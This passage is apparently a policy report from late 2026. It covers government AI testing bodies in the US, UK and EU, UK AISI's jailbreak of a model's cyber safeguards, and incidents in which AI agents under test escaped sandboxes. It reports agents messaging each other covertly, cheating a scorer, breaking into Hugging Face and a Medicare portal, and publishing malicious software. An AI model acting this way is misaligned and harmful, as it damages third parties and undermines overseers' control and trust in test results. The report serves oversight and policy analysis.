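The estimates differ mainly because they cover different work. In IFP's $84 million version, $38.3 million is for developing tests and standards, running the tests and monitoring the field, excluding computing and support staff. Its $26 million version would still pay for core tests of cyber capability on new models. So the government could fund the kind of testing missing in June for much less than the largest proposals would cost.

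The Federation's figure is higher partly because it includes a computing centre secure enough to hold a developer's model weights. Some tests require the weights, and hostile states would try to steal them. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 specialised chips might be enough, far fewer than developers use for training. Testers don't need such a centre to check a bypass like "fix this code", since they can send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

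The Federation also wants CAISI's director to be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to call urgent meetings of senior security officials. This part of the proposal deals most directly with what went wrong in June, because it would ensure that someone with technical staff was in the discussion when a company's chief executive phoned with a warning. But the president could still act before the tests were done. None of these proposals, as their proponents and Transformer describe them, would require BIS to get CAISI's assessment before restricting a model or soon afterwards.

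The AI Security and Innovation Act is modest, but it has advanced furthest. If it is the bill FedScoop describes as H.R. 9363, the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount in committee and withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet be sure of the right figure. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that capped the funding at $20 million, and both explanations may be true.

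Putting CAISI into law would make it harder for the White House to close the office or strip it of its duties. It wouldn't necessarily have kept Burns in place or prevented the halt to publication, unless the law also protected the director's job and the right to publish. A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Some members of Congress want to move CAISI out of NIST, and a few have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable American product. The Energy Department has experience with national security work and large computers. The Pentagon has military expertise, but it is in a legal fight with Anthropic, so few people would trust its testers to judge that company's models neutrally.

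Moving CAISI wouldn't by itself give it more influence. It already shares a department and a secretary with BIS, yet it didn't test Amazon's claim before the letter went out. A clear duty to consult CAISI would do more. NIST's reputation for careful measurement also matters, because companies hand over their models voluntarily and have to trust whoever receives them.

### From CAISI to CAISSI, September to December 2026

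In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now, so the renaming gave the office no new powers.

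On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities, including in cybersecurity, and hire outsiders to assess them. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that board committees will receive the audits and make sure the companies fix any shortcomings.

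Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how the government should deal with the risks of AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity and how companies report breaches.

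CAISI's position became less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The story also matters for the Fable 5 decision, because a senior Commerce official says in it that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the office six months earlier, in April.

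If Cairncross accepted, he was helping to run the government's testing office when he joined the calls with Anthropic on 12 June. He could then easily have asked the office to test Amazon's claim, and a shortage of experts would not be a good explanation for why no test took place. But Reuters doesn't report how the arrangement worked, and the White House official it quoted spoke of coordination problems.

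By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politics or industry influence the findings. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, because closer access would make it easier for testers to warn decision-makers and for decision-makers to discourage unwelcome results. Publishing the methods and main results would make such pressure easier to detect.

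The office is still publishing guidance. On 16 October it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI system acts outside its instructions during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), written with CISA and the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center, includes advice on collecting evidence and notifying the government. The three agencies can evidently work together on technical questions, but writing guidance over weeks or months is different from judging a jailbreak in an afternoon.

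Cairncross lost his job in November, while the White House was facing criticism over outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for flaws that AI models had found. Senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. A person familiar with the change said that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. That explanation may be partly an excuse, but the senators' doubts predate it. Those doubts matter because he was the cybersecurity official among those who weighed in on Fable 5.

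Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former corporate head of cybersecurity, to replace him. Clayton is also acting as National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms her, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. That puts one person in charge of the intelligence community, the task force on AI and the White House's cyber office. The arrangement could speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer senior officials who can question a weak technical claim.

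On 3 December task force members met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal controls, and a board committee will aim to have met to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could give officials a second source of evidence when a company claims that a jailbreak is minor. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and as of November the administration had not said how it would check compliance with the accord.

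## Britain and the European Union: testing expertise and enforcement powers

Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, can measure what a model would do in a cyberattack, but it cannot stop a company from releasing the model. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model and press for its withdrawal, but it has had those powers only since 2 August 2026. In June, officials in Washington made little visible use of published safeguard tests like Britain's, and they had no set procedure like the EU's for moving from a suspicion to an order.

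### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI dates from 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced models in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its cyber tests is The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which show how far each attempt got. The model uses Kali Linux, a collection of tools for penetration testers.

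UK AISI lets the model read and write up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each attempt, so it can repeatedly try an approach, read the error message and try another.

In April, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute's results for Mythos 5 appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on capabilities and safety released with the model on 9 June.

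| Model | Results published | The Last Ones: complete attacks out of 10 | Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | Not completed |
| Mythos 5, early versions | June | 6 | Not completed |

Counting complete attacks is a crude measure because an attempt that fails at step 31 scores the same as one that fails at step 2. The average number of steps completed is more informative, and in April it was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

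A long chain also magnifies small differences in skill. In a simplified case where a model succeeds at each step with probability *s* and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes the 32-step attack with probability *s*³². Raising *s* from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would therefore double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, but the example shows how a modest improvement can look like a sudden jump.

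The gap between three and six completions is also weak evidence by itself, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would, by chance, differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, so a real improvement is more likely.

UK AISI concluded that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. A government that approves a model after testing an early version may therefore be approving something weaker than what customers will get. The institute's results for Mythos 5 come from early versions and may understate the finished model's capabilities.

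### What the range adds to a jailbreak report

Amazon's report showed that Fable 5 would help with some known or planted flaws if a user reworded a request. It could not show what the model would do in a long attack if its safeguards failed completely, how reliably it would do it, or whether other models could do the same. The Last Ones helps answer all three questions, because every model is tested on the same task several times.

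The June results showed that Mythos 5 could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so an official who had read them had reason to take any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards seriously. The results did not show whether "fix this code" gave anyone access to that ability.

These results have the same limits that the testers noted for Kimi K3, such as the absence of defenders. The range also lacks many security tools that real companies use, so UK AISI could not say in April whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

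The institute has since built a harder range, Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine, older and less secure protocols switched off, and signed network traffic that an intruder can't alter unnoticed. As of June, these basic defences had kept every model from completing the range's 23 steps. The furthest any model had got was step 21, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others. Nobody responds to the alarms on this range either, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would do against a security team that was watching.

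In July UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a mistake in the test may get a score that overstates its hacking skill, so someone has to read the records of what it did. An official who sees only the final score has to rely on the testers to do that.

Regular testing also shows how quickly comparisons go out of date. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain because the institute has only six tasks of eight hours or more. In July it found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had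 been six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding independently supports the claim in the security experts' open letter that Chinese models were only months behind.

### UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5

UK AISI also tested the safeguards that Fable 5 had at its launch. Its findings, which Anthropic printed in the system card, were more worrying than the public accounts of Amazon's report:

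- Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that made the model answer single offensive questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
- After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools, and it sometimes carried out several steps of a malicious task.
- They could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

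UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, since its technique worked in more than one area and partly worked on long tasks, but it did not claim to have one. The institute called the results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long the results took, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

Other testers had much less success. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Another outside tester tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

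These results are compatible with UK AISI's. To win, competitors had to get the model to complete a task, which UK AISI could not reliably do with long tasks either. Competitors also lacked the direct access needed to automate their attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic could have prepared for the 30 published jailbreaks that the tester used, whereas UK AISI developed its own. A regulator that relied only on competitions or published techniques would have thought the safeguards stronger than a skilled team found them to be.

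Anthropic wrote in the same document that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", meaning specialists hired to break them. Early results were mixed by that standard. The safeguards against complete long attacks held for about the first two days, but those against single answers failed within hours.

The findings are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. Anthropic classifies developing an exploit as high-risk. UK AISI's answers on exploitation may have been too general or too simple to count as exploit development, or Anthropic may have had only later reports in mind. The published findings don't include the questions or the answers, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the answers were.

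A user who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would gain far more capability than Opus 4.8 offers, even though Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report. Anthropic tested how often models could turn known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, with the browser's outer protections removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 8.8%.

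An official who had read UK AISI's findings on the Tuesday would have learned little from Amazon's call on the Thursday. It was already public that skilled testers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon was reporting another bypass, on easier material. The findings might have justified asking Anthropic to delay the launch until the British tests were complete. They would have been a more defensible reason for caution than "fix this code", and asking for a delay would not have required an emergency order three days later.

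### British resources, and access by consent

UK AISI recruited quickly. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford and taken on 23 researchers, and by that May its technical team had more than 30 members. It also opened an office in San Francisco. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from the institute and its partners by February 2026, more than CAISI's budget for this year.

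The institute can advise the Prime Minister directly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If a company's chief executive called Downing Street about a jailbreak, the Prime Minister could consult an adviser who has a technical team.

UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on how to protect themselves. After the Mythos Preview tests, UK AISI referred companies to NCSC guidance on security updates and access controls. The government can use capability tests in this way without restricting the model. The two bodies have also studied how the rules for reporting software vulnerabilities could apply to bypasses of AI safeguards.

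The institute has had an agreement with its American counterpart since April 2024 covering joint tests and staff exchanges. It deepened its partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its ties to these companies help it understand their models, but also give it a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products it criticises.

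The institute cannot stop a release or examine a model that a company chooses not to share. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The newspaper described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and said that comparable American organisations had received access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), also citing the newspaper, says the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

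Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, and UK officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects this to happen more often because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. But one model is weak evidence of a trend. The Cabinet Office, a central government department, pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier.

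Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. The episode supports his argument about access, but a right to test models would not by itself give the institute a say over their release. Parliament could let it inspect every model and still leave the release decision to the developer or a minister.

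The American order of June covered foreign nationals everywhere, so on its terms it also applied to British testers who were still working on Fable 5's safeguards. A company can't share a model with a friendly government if its own government forbids it, and if a British law required access, the company could not obey both governments. Testers can also cause harm, and UK AISI disclosed this summer that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

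### The AI Act's steps from a question to a fine

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which people can use for many kinds of task. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that they apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Anthropic provides its models in Europe through an Irish subsidiary.

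The main steps are in Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act:

1. The AI Office can begin with an informal conversation. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice.
2. The Commission can demand documents and other information. It has to give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. It can fine a company just for refusing.
3. If the information isn't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It has to consult a board of representatives from the member states first. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, if it gives reasons.
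4. The Commission can ask the company to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it. The law firm WSGR gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

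The Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can also start the process by alerting the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. They must describe the facts and explain their reasons. The AI Office can then demand information or evaluate the model. A warning from a rival or an investor could still reach the Commission first, but the panel would have a recognised way to tell officials whether the warning was serious.

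Article 94 gives the company a right to reply by applying an existing rule from EU product law. Under that rule, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. In urgent cases they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably not have met this standard, since it named a legal ground but gave no supporting facts. Under the EU procedure, the Commission would have had to say what it thought the bypass allowed. Anthropic could then have answered with its comparison of other models, and independent experts could have repeated the comparison.

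Evaluation under the Act could also test a developer's own judgement of how dangerous its model is. Anthropic places Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, which is for models that still need people to complete large operations. UK AISI's results give reason to question this, because Mythos 5 finished a 32-step attack by itself in six of ten attempts, though on a small network without defenders. Anthropic added strong safeguards anyway, but another company might treat the lower tier as a reason not to add them.

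### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission's first announcements dealt with enforcement procedures. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has opened one channel for complaints, another through which people who work with AI companies can report violations securely, and a third for businesses that build products on someone else's model. If the third channel had existed in June, it would have suited Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models.

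The office also has a new scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who will support its work on testing models. The European Commission describes him as an expert on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. That is relevant, but one adviser can't run a programme of cyber tests.

The Commission says it has established the structures and skills it needs to use its powers, but others doubt it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a legal analysis, draws its evidence on staffing mainly from a report by the policy group Pour Demain. That report found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The right to appoint independent experts would fill some gaps, but the office would still need enough specialists of its own to choose them, set the tests and recognise a bad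 report.

So far the AI Office seems to prefer persuasion. It planned to continue its compliance dialogues after 2 August, and perhaps intensify them, while keeping its formal powers in reserve. This is a sensible start, because a company will usually explain more in a private conversation than in answer to a legal demand. But outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue is getting results or the company is using it to delay.

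The Commission already has experience with enforcement against AI products. In January it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with the platform's Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Officials could see the harm in that case by looking at the images, but a cyber case would require them to judge code.

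ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and three months after Anthropic released it. According to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW, ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Like UK AISI, ENISA obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation rather than through a demand under the Act.

The AI Office might have a good case for demanding access to Mythos 5. Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5 isn't on the European market because it is available only to selected partners. But Anthropic sells Fable 5 there, which has the same underlying model. The office could argue that its right to evaluate Fable 5 extends to what the model can do without safeguards, because that determines how much harm a jailbreak could cause.

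### Access, action and reasons compared

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | BIS, in the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Only if the developer agrees | The Commission can demand it | BIS did not need it; CAISI tests models that developers share voluntarily |
| Power to restrict a model | None | The Commission can ask for withdrawal and fine a company that refuses | Immediate licence requirement, with criminal penalties |
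| Reasons | It issues no orders, but often publishes results and their limits | Exact grounds, with a right to reply | A finding of "unacceptable risk"; the letter gave no supporting facts |

UK AISI's lack of enforcement powers has some advantages. A developer may share more with testers who can't punish it, and the institute doesn't have to defend an earlier order when new results come in. But a developer can ignore the institute's findings, for example by releasing a model while the testers are improving a jailbreak.

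The European design depends more on the ability of the officials applying it. Officials who can't understand an exploit could request and receive extensive test results and still not know whether the model is dangerous. The duty to give reasons would at least expose a weak technical claim to people who can check it, starting with the company.

Neither Britain nor the EU requires government approval before a model is released, so both may learn of a problem only after the public has access. That is too late if people have already downloaded the model.

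### Would the European procedure be too slow?

An attacker with a working jailbreak could do a lot of damage in ten working days. That period, counted from Friday 12 June, would have ended on 26 June, the day the American government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected users. If the bypass had been as serious as some officials believed, the public would still have had access to Fable 5 for two more weeks during the legal correspondence.

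The urgent route answers much of this objection. The Commission could ask for an immediate restriction, state its grounds and hear the company afterwards. The wording of Article 93 also leaves room to act quickly, because it ties requests for safety measures to the results of an evaluation but doesn't expressly set the same condition for withdrawing a model. A court might still apply the condition to withdrawals, so the Commission would take a legal risk by acting before any evaluation.

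The practical difficulties could be greater than the legal ones. A withdrawal order is technically a request, and the penalty for ignoring it is a fine, which takes time to impose. A company that thought the Commission was wrong might keep selling the model and fight the case, whereas the American letter, which was backed by criminal penalties, worked within hours.

Testing need not take weeks. UK AISI first jailbroke Fable 5 within a few hours, although it needed days to learn how far the technique went. It was that fast because it already had the model, the staff and years of experience with similar tests. The AI Office could prepare in the same way by arranging access to the most capable models before anything goes wrong and keeping difficult code ready for tests. It could then test a reported bypass over a weekend and compare the result with those from weaker models before deciding whether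 to use the urgent route.

A weekend of testing would catch a bypass that plainly worked on hard tasks, but it could not rule out a worse result later, as UK AISI's unfinished work shows. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime, and they could justify a temporary restriction with a review date more easily than an open-ended one.

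## Authorised AI security tests that reached real systems

A regulator can use an urgent procedure only if somebody tells it that something has gone wrong. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them, and in one case the victim's government did not hear about it for almost three months. The security work in Missouri and Iowa was harmless but looked like crime, whereas these AI tests were legitimate when they began but reached systems whose owners had never agreed to them.

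### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities. The test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards, as capability tests often require. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

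According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories, passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data. They also got into accounts on four other services, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that OpenAI found no wider effects there. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

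The agents were trying to score well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes the agents less like criminals, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion into its systems.

### The alerts that OpenAI misjudged

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

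- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server. Late that month a team at OpenAI noticed the messages, and also saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July there was another alert, after the agents had overloaded the same server. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

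The agents reached the internet by a different route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's staff had the technical skill to trace the June activity to the right test and recognise the July compromise, but they misjudged what the agents might do next. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board that staff had identified on 27 June. One plausible reason is that everyone knew the activity came from a hacking test, where some hacking is expected. The same traffic from an unknown source would probably have looked like a break-in.

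CyberScoop's report *OpenAI* says the company blamed the incident as much on alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends) as on security. Officials who asked only whether the sandbox was secure would have missed the alignment problem.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment.

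Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as earlier accounts had suggested. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

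Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, also writes that OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 7 to 13 July. They could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but because the period began after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, they did not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier. Most of what the public knows about those alerts comes from OpenAI, which misjudged them.

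Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised two other limits of the investigation: the investigators could not question the research model, which was involved in 95% of the attack activity, and OpenAI had redacted details about it. The redactions may matter less than he suggests. According to a copy of METR's post in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the post notes it.

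According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log all such incidents and have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for that work. But the July investigation supports the proposal, because an investigator who could choose the dates would have started in May.

### The Medicare portal

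In the Australian incident, OpenAI was evaluating an internal model and had asked an agent to research medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

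| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects its agents to it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public finds out | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Late September |
| First official action | 22 July: a congressman raises it at a hearing. 9 September: a Senate investigation opens | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline |

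Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did, but did not know who it was. The two companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through billions of earlier runs. It then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They wrote to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the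 public.

OpenAI could have reached someone more senior. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### Which delays more expertise would have shortened

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the breach for the first 83 days, so a team of AI testers at the agency would have had nothing to examine during that time.

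Better monitoring might have helped, though. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems within days. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The agent had done much less on the Medicare site than the agents did at Hugging Face, which made it harder to notice. But the agency could have found an intrusion in its own logs without knowing that an AI model was responsible.

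Services Australia had the experts it needed to check the flaw, but OpenAI's warning took days to reach them. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and staff first saw it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify the claim after the weekend, and on Tuesday the agency's penetration testers helped confirm the flaw. That evening Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline.

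The agency lacked expertise in AI safety. It rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for its minister said there were no regulatory implications. The rating was reasonable given how little data was taken. But an AI agent had broken into a government website without anyone asking it to, and within two months the government was planning a new regulator because of the incident. A specialist in AI safety would probably have seen why the break-in mattered.

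Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. It was told after a member of the minister's staff asked that day whether anyone had involved it. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the problem, limiting it and looking for further intrusions. These priorities were sensible, but forwarding the email to the institute would not have delayed the work.

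### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package for other programmers to install, and it ran on 15 systems.

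The Fable 5 controls came after the first of these tests but before the disclosure. In June, officials took Mythos 5 offline within about a day of a warning about minor, known flaws. By then, a model in one of Anthropic's own tests may already have broken into a real organisation. If officials had known of such a breach, they would have had better evidence of danger than the Amazon report. But an order restricting foreign customers would have been a poor remedy, because these breaches began in tests, and a developer can test a model without selling it to anyone.

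Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases like the one in Australia. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no breaches of Australian government websites. As with OpenAI's review, outsiders have to rely on the company's search of its own records.

### What American officials did

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at a House hearing as a reason to give CAISI more money, according to FedScoop. More funding would help CAISI test models and perhaps the sandboxes that hold them. But CAISI would not have learned about the June and July alerts through more funding alone, because it depends on what companies choose to share.

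Hawley opened a Senate investigation on 9 September. He sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions and called its decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's report partly supports him, because staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal server and let the run continue. But they did not know that agents would attack another company two weeks later, and OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July. Hawley asked for records of how the company handled such behaviour, which could show who knew what in June, and set a deadline of 1 October.

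Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have prompted it. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. On 14 October, it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Subpoenas can get the FTC information it lacks, but it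 will still need people who can tell from an incident log whether a company should have stopped a test.

### What Australia decided

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which had itself handled the incident. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders can't check how it explained the delays.

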